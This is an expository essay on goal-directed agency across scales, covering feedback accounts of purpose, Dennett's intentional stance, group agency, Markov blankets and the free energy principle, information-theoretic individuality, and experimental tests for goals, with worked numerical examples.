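# Agency and intelligence across scales, from cells to groups to machines

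## What one description of agency at every scale would have to do

Agency, in its broadest sense, is the capacity to act in pursuit of a goal. People ascribe it first to one another and to animals, but also to wholes with many parts. A flatworm fragment regrows its missing head or tail and stops once the worm is complete. An ant colony feeds itself and moves to a better nest. A firm pursues a larger share of its market for decades while its entire staff turns over. Each seems to pursue a goal that none of its parts pursues. No single cell appears to be trying to build a worm, and most of the firm's employees may care about little beyond their pay and their colleagues.

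Several research programmes treat this as one puzzle and hope to find a single description of goals and intelligence that fits a cell, a tissue, a colony, a firm and a group of AI systems. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, the developmental biologist Michael Levin (2022) argues that every known thinking being is already a collective, because all of them consist of parts, and in living things the parts are agents too. On that view, a person poses the same puzzle as an ant colony, and people overlook it only because being a person feels like having one centre of control.

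### Terms

- An *agent* is a system whose behaviour one can predict well by treating it as choosing actions that serve a goal.
- A *goal* is a state or outcome that a system tends to bring about by different routes when something disturbs it. Levin looks for two marks: the system reaches the state from different starting points, and it still gets there when something interferes.
- *Intelligence* is competence at reaching goals. Levin pictures it as skill in moving through a space of possible states towards the preferred ones without getting stuck in a local minimum, a spot where every small step makes things worse although a better region lies further off. The space need not be physical. The set of shapes a body could take is one such space.
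- A *collective* is a system whose parts one can treat as agents, and each such part is a *member*.
- A *level* is a position in a nesting of parts and wholes, such as cell, organ, organism, colony. A *degree* is how much agency or intelligence a system has, whatever its level. A colony sits at a higher level than an ant and might still have less of both.

Formal theories usually write goals down in one of two ways. In expected utility theory every outcome gets a number, its utility, which measures how much the agent prefers it. For each available action one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products,

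$$EU(a)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,u(o),$$

and the agent takes the action with the largest total. The philosopher Christian List (2014), in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, works through the arithmetic for a bet that pays one dollar if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise. Someone who puts the chance of a win at 0.6 expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 dollars, which is 60 cents, and will pay up to that much if average winnings are all that matter to them.

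The other format is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. Distributions normally represent beliefs, but active inference, the theory that agents act and learn to make their observations match what they expect, also uses them to represent goals. An animal "expects" a body temperature near its normal one and acts to make that expectation come true. We can translate between the two formats up to a point. If we define each outcome's utility as the logarithm of its probability and ignore the value of gathering information, a system that acts to fulfil its expectations also maximises expected utility.

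### What "without a soul" rules out

These programmes do without two traditional explanations. One is a vital force that living matter has and machines lack. The other is an inner observer, a self that surveys the whole situation and gives orders. An inner observer would leave agency unexplained, because the observer's own goals would still need explaining.

An observer can establish that a system such as an ant colony pursues goals without deciding whether it is conscious. Levin sets consciousness aside for most of his paper, though he thinks that sentience is closely tied to goal-directed activity. List discussed the consciousness of groups separately, in *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2018), seven years after he and Philip Pettit published *Group Agency*. Levin's wider views go further than his tests. Closer To Truth's *Levin's Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* links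 his framework to a doctrine that minds enter physical systems from a "Platonic" space, so that engineers build only the interfaces. A reader can reject that doctrine and keep the tests, which concern only how well one can predict and control a system.

### Purpose as feedback

A respectable account of purpose that doesn't require a soul dates from 1943. Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to wartime work by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They drew on this work in a short essay with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). The essay considers only an object's inputs and outputs, and leaves its internal structure aside. It defines behaviour as purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which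 the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event.

Their model case is a torpedo that homes in on a ship. Signals from the ship show how far off course the torpedo is, and the size and direction of that error determine the correction. The correction shrinks the error, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this negative feedback. A clock has no such cycle. Its designer had a purpose, but its movement does not work towards any final condition. A gun can be fired for a purpose or at random, and a roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose.

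Negative feedback also answers the old objection that purpose requires the future to cause the present. The torpedo steers by its current error, and the goal is only the standard for measuring that error.

The account also explains one way such machines fail. If the correction is too strong, the machine overshoots, receives an even stronger signal in the opposite direction, and swings more and more widely until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues point out that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, spill a glass of water in the same way when they lift it to drink. They offer only this similarity and a guess about the cerebellum's function, with no measurements, but we would expect such a similarity if a single analysis fits machines and organisms. They also rank purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows its target,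 a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, and a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the stone and the target.

Two weaknesses remain. The definition depends largely on the words "may be interpreted", as the three men concede. And because a frog's strike at a fly is too quick to correct midway, they require only that signals from the goal direct the behaviour at some time, possibly before the movement starts. However, the account does not require the error to register in any one place, so it can apply to a colony in which no single ant measures how hungry the colony is.

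### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from the predictor's side. Someone who wants to know what a thing will do next can choose among three strategies, or stances. From the physical stance one works out the outcome from the thing's material and the laws of physics. From the design stance one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what its design is for: an alarm clock will ring at the hour on the dial, whether it has a spring or a battery inside. (For an alarm clock full of liquid helium, he advises a return to physics.)

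Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent. We work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation, and then which desires, and predict that it will do whatever would serve those desires if the beliefs were true. In chess, this narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense, and that being a believer involves nothing more.

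An observer is free to choose a stance, but how well it then works is an objective fact. Robert Nozick pressed the worry that agency depends on the observer by imagining Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone and so would never need the intentional stance. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. A broker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of finger and voice, and the market responds the same way to all of them. Only someone who groups those movements as "ordering 500 shares" sees the pattern.

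Researchers choose different descriptions of the same system. Jonas Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, gives the example of the slime mould, a brainless single-celled organism that finds the shortest route through a maze to food. He suggests that a control theorist would model it as a set of feedback loops, and a developmental biologist as a prime example of distributed intelligence. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that it is an agent, on the grounds that it lacks memory and represented goals, while a computer scientist would see optimisation without an agent. Hallgren concludes that calling something an agent is a way of compressing its behaviour, chosen for the predictions it yields. This fits Dennett's realism better than it may seem to, because the four researchers can still compare their predictions and find out whose compression loses the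 least information.

### Degree and level

Two claims often appear together in this literature. The first is that agency comes in degrees, with no threshold between systems that have it and systems that do not. The second is that the same theory holds at every level.

Dennett argues that representation comes in degrees by imagining a thermostat that is gradually improved. It gets an eye that can spot shivering occupants, then some knowledge of geography, then the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer. Its internal states become more specifically about heat and that room, but he finds "no magic moment" at which representation begins. Levin adds that no generation of animals with true cognition can have had parents with none. He also argues that engineers could in principle build hybrids with any proportion of living cells to robot parts, and that there is no percentage at which real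 preferences start.

These arguments work well against a line based on what a system is made of or how it originated, but less well against a threshold in what it can do. Water warms gradually but boils at a definite temperature, and a gradual series of hybrids could likewise contain an abrupt change in what they can do. Levin holds that nobody has shown such a jump, and he treats the degree of agency in any system as a question for experiment.

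Agency could come in degrees, from thermostat to human, and a firm might still need different mathematics from the people in it. A single definition could also apply at different scales without allowing for degrees. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) defines an agent relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality. Something qualifies if its responses meet the standard in every context. This yes-or-no definition applies to both members and groups, though the paper also measures degrees of collective agency as a further step. An experiment that finds a little goal-directedness in a cell therefore supports the claim that agency comes in degrees, but leaves open whether a tissue's goals follow the same rules as a cell's.

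### What the theory has to deliver

In *Hierarchical Agency*, a lightly edited conversation with the language model Claude, AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit lists three requirements for a theory of agents within agents.

The objects at every level must be of the same type. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a "contract" fails this requirement, because a contract is not an agent and cannot vote in a larger group. The theory must also be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between layers and cases where the whole gains agency while its members lose it. For example, a corporation that tries to make its employees more loyal has a goal about another layer, which the theory must be able to express. Finally, the objects must represent intentions. Kulveit thinks Cartesian frames, a formalism by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, don't do this well enough, because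 they suit actions better than beliefs or goals.

Kulveit uses "scale-free" for the requirement that agents at every scale be the same type of object. In a fuller sense, the rules must also hold at every scale, so that the theory stays true when one zooms in from an agent to its members or out from a set of agents to their collective. A theory with agents at every level still fails this requirement if it assumes harmony inside each agent and rivalry only between agents. That assumption makes one level special, and it is false for a divided committee. Coalitional agency is a proposal to fix this problem by having members bargain and compete inside the whole.

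The theory must also rule some systems out, which is hard. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction that it will not move is always correct. He disqualifies the lectern because everyone already knew what it would do and chose the beliefs to fit. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the same problem mathematically. Any system can be given a constant utility function, under which all outcomes are equally good, so whatever it does counts as a best choice. They require a non-trivial agent to follow different policies in at least two contexts.

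The lectern fails that test, but the test is easy to pass, and people disagree about how much stricter it should be. Levin refuses to say that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold, since no theory of thermos cognition improves on thermodynamics. He and Dennett both accept the thermostat as a minimal case. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* sets a stricter condition, that talk of goals is worthwhile only where no single mechanism accounts for the same range of behaviour. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensation, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. A simple thermostat does everything through one mechanism, so it would seem to fail Bennett's condition.

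The description must also exclude some collectives, even when every member is an agent. Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what separates a higher-level agent from agents who merely happen to be together, so he asks whether the intentional stance helps. It does for a corporation but probably not for a crowd in a shopping mall. A reader's review of Kulveit's post offers a toy model with a sharper answer. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both choose to flip. Each choice makes sense on its own if each player thinks that the other would outguess a fixed choice. If the pair is instead treated as one agent choosing among joint actions, its utility for the double flip is the average of its utilities for the four possible results, which cannot exceed the highest of the four. No goal therefore makes the double flip the pair's uniquely best choice, so the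 two players are agents but do not form a collective one.

### Whose goal it is

Saying that a group wants something can be shorthand for describing its members' attitudes. List distinguishes three kinds of attitude. Aggregate attitudes summarise the members' attitudes by some rule, such as taking the majority view. Common attitudes are ones that all members hold and are aware of sharing. Corporate attitudes are ones that a group holds as an agent in its own right. Only corporate attitudes imply a group agent. "Teenagers like Facebook", for example, reports an aggregate attitude, so it doesn't imply that teenagers form a group agent.

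Even where there is a group agent, its goal could be its own in at least four senses:

1. The goal arises from the collective's own upkeep, or from selection among collectives.
2. The members' views do not fix it issue by issue.
3. It is not merely a weighting of the members' goals.
4. One needs it in order to predict what the group will do.

A goal can have one of these properties and lack others. If all the partners in a firm want profit above everything, "the firm wants profit" may predict the firm's behaviour very well, but it is also what each partner wants. Now suppose two partners each care only about their own income and value every pound equally. A weighted sum of their utilities is highest when one partner gets everything or, if the weights are equal, is the same however the money is divided. If the partnership insists on an even split, no weighted sum of the partners' utilities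 can produce that preference.

The sense about issues can sound as if something beyond the members must be at work. Suppose a board of three has agreed to open a second plant if and only if demand is strong and the bank will lend, and votes on each condition separately. Ana believes both. Ben believes only that demand is strong, and Cara only that the bank will lend. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the board adopts the goal of opening the plant, although Ben and Cara both oppose it. Now suppose Ben and Cara come to doubt both conditions. Nobody's view on the plant has changed, since Ana still favours it and the other two still oppose it. But both conditions now fail, so the board drops its goal.

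The members' views and the voting rule together fully determine the board's goal, but the members' views about the plant alone are not enough. So the board's goal doesn't show the simpler kind of dependence that List calls propositionwise supervenience, in which the group's attitude to a proposition depends only on the members' attitudes to that same proposition.

Philosophers dispute how much follows from its failure. In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit inferred that facts about group agents do not readily reduce to facts about individuals, and that one cannot predict the group from its members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that the inference is invalid. The board example supports this objection, because anyone who knows all six opinions and the voting rule can work out the decision without treating the board as an agent. Whether treating a group as an agent helps predict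 what it does needs separate evidence. Jørgensen and colleagues ask whether treating the group's joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour, and a group could pass that test even if every member shared its goal.

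## Deciding where a system ends

Before anyone can test whether an ant colony has a goal, they have to decide what the colony includes. It includes the ants, and perhaps the nest and the food store too. It is no easier to decide what a person includes. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of 37 trillion microbes in a human body alongside 30 trillion human cells. Skins and membranes offer a first boundary, but worker ants share no skin, and an active virus consists largely of components that its host's genes encode.

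Researchers can use statistical methods to look for a boundary in how variables depend on one another. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle starts from variables that screen a system off from its surroundings. The information theory of individuality measures how well a system's own past predicts its future.

### Markov blankets

A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside of a system statistically independent:

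$$p(\text{inside},\text{outside}\mid\text{blanket})=p(\text{inside}\mid\text{blanket})\;p(\text{outside}\mid\text{blanket}).$$

If we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside.

A hypothetical model of a cell has three variables. Sugar outside the cell is plentiful or scarce with equal probability. A receptor on the membrane is on 80% of the time when sugar is plentiful and 20% of the time when it is scarce. A gene inside is on 90% of the time when the receptor is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Sugar affects the gene only through the receptor.

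Sugar and gene are correlated, since the gene is on 74% of the time when sugar is plentiful and 26% of the time when it is scarce. But they are independent once the state of the receptor is known. In 100 moments when the receptor is on, sugar is plentiful in 80 and scarce in 20. The gene is on in 72 of the 80 and 18 of the 20, which is 90% either way. Sugar and gene are also independent when the receptor is off, so the receptor is a Markov blanket between them.

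In a modified version of the example, some sugar seeps through the membrane and acts directly on the gene. When the receptor is on, the gene is now always on if sugar is plentiful and on half the time if it is scarce. When the receptor is off, the gene behaves as before. The gene is still on in 80 + 10 = 90 of the 100 moments when the receptor is on, so someone who recorded only the receptor and the gene would notice no difference. But plentiful sugar and an active gene now coincide in 80 of those moments, while the product is still 72, so the condition fails and the receptor is no longer a blanket.

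*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule for finding one variable's blanket in a larger network. The blanket contains the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. The last group matters because two causes of the same effect become informative about each other once we know the effect. If a smoke alarm sounds and there is no fire, burnt toast becomes more likely.

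Free energy theorists also divide the blanket into *sensory states*, through which the outside affects the inside, and *active states*, through which the inside affects the outside. In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) suggest that a cell's sensory states are the receptors in its membrane and its active states are the protein filaments underneath.

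### From a blanket to apparent inference

The next ingredient is *variational free energy*, a measure of how badly a system's beliefs and sensations fit a model of its surroundings. For a sensory state $s$ and an unknown outside state $\varphi$, we can write it as

$$F=-\log_2 p(s)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\varphi)\,\|\,p(\varphi\mid s)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the *generative model*, a set of probabilities for outside states and the sensations they cause, and $q$ is the belief the inside encodes. The first term is *surprise*, which is large for improbable sensations. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum q\log_2(q/p)$, which measures how far the belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give and is zero when they match. Since the divergence is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise.

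Suppose the cell's receptor is on. Under the model, this has a probability of 0.5, so the surprise is 1 bit. Given that the receptor is on, the probability that sugar is plentiful is 0.8. If the inside of the cell encodes that probability, free energy is 1 bit. If it encodes 0.5 instead, the divergence adds 0.32 bits. A change inside the cell can remove the extra 0.32 bits, and in the theory this change is called perception.

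A cell can reduce its surprise by acting. If the model assigns a 90% probability to plentiful sugar, an active receptor has a probability of 0.74 and a surprise of 0.43 bits, while an inactive one has a surprise of 1.94 bits. A cell that swims towards sugar therefore keeps its average surprise low. In this way, active inference represents a preference as an expectation.

The free energy principle claims that lasting things with blankets behave as if they did all this. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, offers what he calls a heuristic proof, and Palacios and colleagues spell out some of its assumptions. In outline, the argument runs:

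1. Forces act over short distances, so distant parts influence one another only through what lies between them. That gives a blanket.
2. A thing that lasts keeps returning to a limited range of states. The states it visits often are, for that thing, probable and so unsurprising.
3. On average, then, its internal and active states change in ways that keep surprise low.
4. Each state of the blanket goes with a typical state of the inside and with a probability distribution over the outside. If we pair the two, the inside looks like a belief about the outside.

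In the invented cell, the gene is usually active when the receptor is, and when the receptor is active there is an 80% chance that sugar is plentiful. We can therefore read "gene on" as the belief "sugar is probably plentiful", and the cell appears to revise its belief whenever the gene switches. The chemistry is the same whether or not we read it this way. Friston writes that internal states will "appear to" engage in inference. More recently, *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (2025) describes any physical thing as one that "looks as if it infers" the properties of its environment.

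### Blankets inside blankets

The definition of a blanket doesn't specify a size, which is the justification for applying the free energy principle at every level. Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that a set of things with blankets can organise itself into a larger thing with its own blanket, from the parts of a cell up to a person and outwards to elements of the local environment. In *Answering Schrödinger's question* (2018), Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues add that time scales lengthen as spatial scales grow, so a cell's purposeful adjustments look like fast random noise at the level of the organ.

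Palacios and colleagues set out to demonstrate the nesting numerically, which they say nobody had yet done. They simulated units with blankets and gave them prior expectations about how they influence their neighbours and how their neighbours influence them. Their conclusion is that such units can assemble a blanket around the whole ensemble, but only with the right sort of generative model. They say explicitly that hierarchy does not arise in just any set of coupled systems. So the same formula can describe a cell and an organ, but the step from one to the other needs suitable expectations, which they credit to evolution. (The AI researcher Richard Ngo has a separate complaint, that active inference leaves out conflict inside an agent.)

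### A group that minimises free energy

Human groups are a harder case than organs, because their members can leave or pursue private ends. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, simulated the smallest possible group, two agents on a ring of 60 positions. Neither agent knows where it is. Each has a one-bit chemical sensor, can move one position in either direction or stay put, and can see its partner's relative position and last move. Each also has two equally attractive targets, one private and one shared with its partner. At each step, an agent takes the action that brings its beliefs about position closest to its preferred beliefs, then updates its actual beliefs.

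Kaufmann and colleagues gave one agent a sharp sensor (0.99 on a scale from 0.01 to 0.99) and the other a poor one (0.05), then varied two abilities. "Theory of mind" let the weak agent learn from its partner. For example, if the strong agent seemed to have settled on a target five cells away, the weak agent could work out its own probable position. "Goal alignment" made both agents ignore their private targets. The team ran each of the four combinations 180 times from random starting points.

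With neither theory of mind nor goal alignment, the strong agent found a target sooner and more accurately than the weak agent, and both agents ended at shared and private targets about equally often. Theory of mind alone made the weak agent faster but did not seem to improve the group's score. Goal alignment alone improved the group's score, though the weak agent was slower than with theory of mind alone. With both, the agents did well individually and as a group.

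To define the group's score, Kaufmann and colleagues imagined many copies of the pair and compared where all the agents were, relative to their food, with where the group "expects" them to be:

$$F_{\text{group}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\text{actual positions}}\,\|\,p_{\text{expected positions}}\big).$$

The expected positions form a bell curve around the food, and one entire run counts as a single step of inference by the group. In a simplified version, each member is either near the food or away from it. If the group expects 80% of its members to be near the food, its free energy is 0.32 bits when half of them are there and also when all of them are. Free energy here measures how far the group is from its expectation, so it is lowest when exactly 80% of the members are near the food.

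The modellers chose that expectation. They also turned goal alignment fully on by hand in two of the four conditions. Agents that ignore their private targets will gather at the shared one, so this setting nearly guaranteed that the group's score would improve. This weakens the claim that collective intelligence emerged from the agents' own dynamics. The theory-of-mind result is more informative, since it shows a member becoming more competent without any apparent gain for the group.

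The group also has no sensory or active states, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, so it has no blanket of its own and cannot respond to anything outside it. They sketch an extended model in which the group would sense and act on a slower time scale, but they did not run it. In the version they ran, the group minimises free energy in the sense that its members end up distributed roughly as the modellers specified.

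### Objections to the free energy principle

Markov blankets began as a tool for networks of variables, where they identify what one needs to know to predict a given variable. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that free energy theorists treat this feature of a model as a physical boundary. In the invented cell, for example, the receptor is a blanket only relative to the three variables we chose. If temperature affects both the sugar and the gene, the receptor is no longer a blanket once we add temperature to the model, even though the cell has not changed.

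Palacios and colleagues give the best reason for linking statistical boundaries to spatial ones. When influence depends on distance, a statistical separation will often be spatial too, so they identify a cell's Markov blanket with its membrane. This seems fair for a cell, whose parts act mainly on their neighbours, but the argument helps much less with a firm, whose members can influence one another from different continents.

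Another objection concerns the derivation. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai use counterexamples to argue that different papers define the blanket in ways that are not equivalent, and that key steps from blanket to inference fail without extra assumptions. A simpler case illustrates their concern. If the gene in the invented cell switches on and off at random, regardless of the receptor, the blanket condition holds perfectly because the gene is independent of everything else, but the gene's state carries no information about sugar. Friston and two colleagues replied that the criticism concerned an early formulation, and discussed what kind of coupling between states the theory requires. Their reply helps the theory by making its conditions explicit, but anyone applying it must then check those conditions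 as well as the blanket.

Miguel Aguilera and colleagues, in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), examined how widely the conditions hold in about the simplest case available, linear systems with weak coupling and random noise. They found that the conditions held only in a narrow range of parameters, and that suitable systems needed a symmetry between perception and action that is unusual in living things. *On Bayesian mechanics* (2023) answers such doubts by reporting that, for a very general class of random systems, the probability of finding a suitable blanket approaches one as the number of dimensions grows, at least approximately.

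If that is right, blankets are common enough for the principle to apply widely. But if nearly every large physical system has one, finding a blanket does not distinguish a colony from a cloud.

It is also unclear whether the model belongs to the system or to the observer. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, point out that an observer can describe even simple feedback systems as doing Bayesian inference with a generative model that the observer supplies. They look instead for variables that the system itself produces and uses. Their example is the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, before oxygen runs out. Bacteria can also evolve to weaken this link when the relation between temperature and oxygen reverses. This is better evidence of a model inside the system than a Markov blanket would be, because the response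 depends on a regularity that can fail. The proposal is still a conceptual framework, though, and needs a measurement that would distinguish one system from another.

### Predicting a system from its own past

Krakauer and colleagues start from a series of measurements, divide the variables into a system $S$ and an environment $E$, and ask what predicts the system's next state, without referring to beliefs. *Mutual information*, $I(X;Y)$, measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty, so a perfect copy of its result carries 1 bit of information about it.

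The total information about the next state splits in two ways:

$$I(S_{n+1};S_n,E_n)=\underbrace{I(S_{n+1};S_n)}_{A^*}+\underbrace{I(S_{n+1};E_n\mid S_n)}_{nC}$$

$$I(S_{n+1};S_n,E_n)=I(S_{n+1};E_n)+\underbrace{I(S_{n+1};S_n\mid E_n)}_{A}$$

In the first split, the system's contribution, $A^*$, is everything its past can predict, and the environment's contribution, $nC$, is only what the environment adds to that prediction. In the second, the environment's contribution is everything it can predict, and the system's contribution, $A$, is only what its past adds. The choice matters when the system's past and the environment carry the same information.

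Four invented systems show how the measures behave. Each has two states, equally likely at the start. The past state and the environment together determine the next state completely, so the total is always 1 bit.

| What the system does | $A^*$ | $nC$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself, in random surroundings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies its surroundings, which change at random | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies its surroundings, which never change | 1 | 0 | 0 |
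| Switches state whenever random surroundings give a signal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

$A^*$ is 1 bit for the system that copies itself and 0 bits for the system that copies random surroundings. But if the surroundings stay the same, the second system's past predicts its future perfectly, and $A^*$ rises to 1 bit even though the system itself retains nothing. $A$ distinguishes the two systems because, once we know the environment, the second system's past adds no information about its future.

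The last system is a case of *synergy*. Neither its past nor the signal alone predicts its next state, but together they determine it. Krakauer and colleagues call $A^*$ organismal individuality and $A$ colonial individuality, because they associate $A$ with microbes and other systems that regulate themselves through continual interaction with their surroundings. In their example with two noisy binary units, a system that depended strongly on a persistent environment also had a high $A^*$ and a low $A$. They interpret this as the system having adapted to its environment. The table suggests that these scores need not mean adaptation, since the shadow of a stationary object would get the same ones.

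*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the theory, proposes finding a boundary by moving variables from the environment into the system one at a time. Adding an animal's metabolism to a description of its movements should improve the predictions, but adding a second animal's limbs probably will not, so we would stop there. But neither $A^*$ nor $A$ can fall as the system grows. Two unrelated self-copying systems score 2 bits if we count them as one, more than either scores alone. In the 2020 version, Krakauer and colleagues therefore concede that these measures cannot locate a precise boundary without a penalty for size.

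In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) adjusted the scores for group size and applied them to a simulated ecosystem. In the simulation, a species' success depends on the populations of the species it interacts with, and mutation turns offspring into members of new species. They ran 10,000 simulations of 100,000 generations for each mutation rate.

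At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species predicted their own future better than single species did, with a peak at five or six. At rates of 0.042 and 0.045, single species scored highest. Above about 0.05, no stable populations remained and the scores fell to zero. No rule in the simulation selected among groups, so the groups emerged from reproduction, mutation and interaction between species. However, the model included dependence between species from the start, and it doesn't establish whether real ecosystems behave this way. In early work on living cells, *Community First Theory* (2026) applies information measures to genetically identical *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, and reports that some cells became coupled to others while the rest became independent or informationally closed.

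All these measures use observed correlations, which can mislead when two things are alike. Doubrovinski (2026) notes in *Individuality from information and intervention* that we cannot distinguish two exact copies by their contents, but disturbing one changes its future without affecting the other's. The paper defines individuals using such disturbances and proves that, in one simple grid-based system, a square region splits into four separate descendants. This single-author preprint studies artificial patterns, so it provides little evidence about cells or firms, but its argument about copies does not depend on the rest of the formalism.

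### Many boundaries pass

A boundary test can reject a proposed boundary, as the leak in the invented cell showed, and it can compare candidates by how well each predicts its own future. More than one candidate will usually pass. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes the edges of a Markov blanket as "essentially relative and variable", and holds that an organism has a great many blankets, one inside another. Someone studying an ant colony should therefore expect the ant, the colony, and the colony with its nest all to pass, and should choose among them based on the behaviour they want to explain.

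Having a Markov blanket does not show that a system has a goal. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept that coupled pendulums fall within the free energy account, and call what they do "mere" active inference. They reserve "adaptive" active inference for systems that can change how they are coupled to their environment, as organisms can and pendulums cannot. This distinction is sensible, but it depends on what the system can do, which we can't tell from the blanket alone.

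The self-copying system in the table illustrates the same point for the information measures. It gets the highest possible score on both $A^*$ and $A$. If someone flips its state, it keeps copying the new state instead of returning to the old one. It has a boundary and a perfect memory, but it does nothing to bring about one state rather than the other.

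## Testing whether a system has goals

The self-copying system never went back after its state was flipped, which showed that it had no preferred state. An experimenter can disturb a cell, a colony or a firm in the same way and see where it ends up. Two other tests also apply to systems of any size or material. One compares how well a goal predicts what the system does with how well a mechanism predicts it. The other checks whether the system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

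### Blocking the usual route

The disturbance test has four steps:

1. Name the suspected goal in advance, as a state that someone can measure.
2. Record how the system normally reaches that state.
3. Block the usual route, or start the system from somewhere else.
4. Check whether it reaches the same state anyway, and how often it would have done so by chance.

The first step excludes cases like Dennett's lectern, where the observer picks a goal to fit whatever happened.

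Hallgren reports that when researchers cut a slime mould's best path through a maze, it quickly finds the second-best one, though he cites no particular experiment for this. The result suggests a goal but leaves the mechanism open. In the control theorist's model that he describes, each segment $i$ of the slime mould's network of tubes has a density $\rho_i$ of living material, which changes according to

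$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt}=\alpha(\rho_i^*-\rho_i)+\beta\sum_j(\rho_j-\rho_i).$$

The first term pulls the segment towards its own target density $\rho_i^*$, and the second reduces differences between the segment and its neighbours. Nothing in the equation represents the route or the maze. Hallgren thinks this model predicts well when the disturbances are familiar, but the developmental biologist's model does better when they are new. Unfamiliar disturbances are therefore more informative, since the system may have a ready-made response to familiar ones.

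The test can mislead in both directions. A chess player in a hopeless position wants to win but still loses, so we can also try milder obstacles. A dammed river can appear to have a goal because it rises, spills over the lowest point of its bank and reaches the sea by a new route. To rule out such cases, it helps to choose an obstacle that the system can only get past by first moving away from its apparent goal. A dog will often walk away from food to get round a fence, but a lake with no inflow stays behind its dam, however far below it the sea lies.

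### What it takes to change the behaviour

Levin also orders systems by what it takes to change their behaviour. He calls this the axis of persuadability in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)*, and it runs from brute-force micromanagement to rational argument:

- *Rewiring.* To make a clock behave differently, someone has to alter its works.
- *Resetting a set point.* Anyone can turn a thermostat from 18 to 21 degrees without knowing how it is wired.
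- *Training.* A dog's owner can change its behaviour with rewards and knows almost nothing about its neurons.
- *Argument.* A good reason may be enough to change what a person does.

The further down this list a system is, the less the experimenter needs to know about its insides. Resetting a set point also directly tests whether a system has a goal. If we change one stored value and the system then uses its existing means to reach the new state, that value was working as a goal.

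One system can occupy several places on the axis. Argument may change which way a person walks home, but it can't lower their fever. *Ensoul* (2023) therefore suggests placing a system on the axis separately for each goal, according to how much information someone must supply to get the goal met. The placement also depends on what people have tried so far, so an animal could rank too low only because nobody has worked out how to train it.

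### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

The river passes the simple disturbance test, but gravity and the lie of the land already predict where the water will go. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make this sort of comparison precise. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs. They call it an *agent* if we describe it by a utility function and assume that it usually takes one of the best actions for that function, with some probability of error. The observer starts with even odds between the two families of description and updates them by Bayes' rule:

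$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{moves})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

$M_g$ is the probability of the observed moves under the agent family, and $M_d$ is their probability under the device family.

Suppose something on a grid can move in four directions, and we see it make five moves, each towards some food. The goal model gives each of these moves a probability of 0.9. The mechanical model makes all four directions equally likely, so it gives each move 0.25. Each move multiplies the odds in favour of the goal model by 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, and five moves multiply them by 3.6⁵, or about 605. If the two models were equally likely at the start, the probability that we are watching an agent rises to 99.8%.

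A sceptic can now write a lookup table with north for the first square, east for the second, and so on. The table gives every observed move a probability of 1, while the goal model gives the five moves a probability of 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the odds favour the table by 1.7 to 1. But the sceptic could have written an equally good table for any five moves, including random ones. Five squares with four directions each allow 4⁵ = 1,024 tables, and before the first move there was no reason to prefer this one. If the mechanical family's prior probability is divided equally among the tables, each gets 1/1,024. Only one table fits, so the family as a whole gives the moves a probability of 1/1,024, which equals 0.25⁵. The odds return to 605 to 1 in favour of the goal model.

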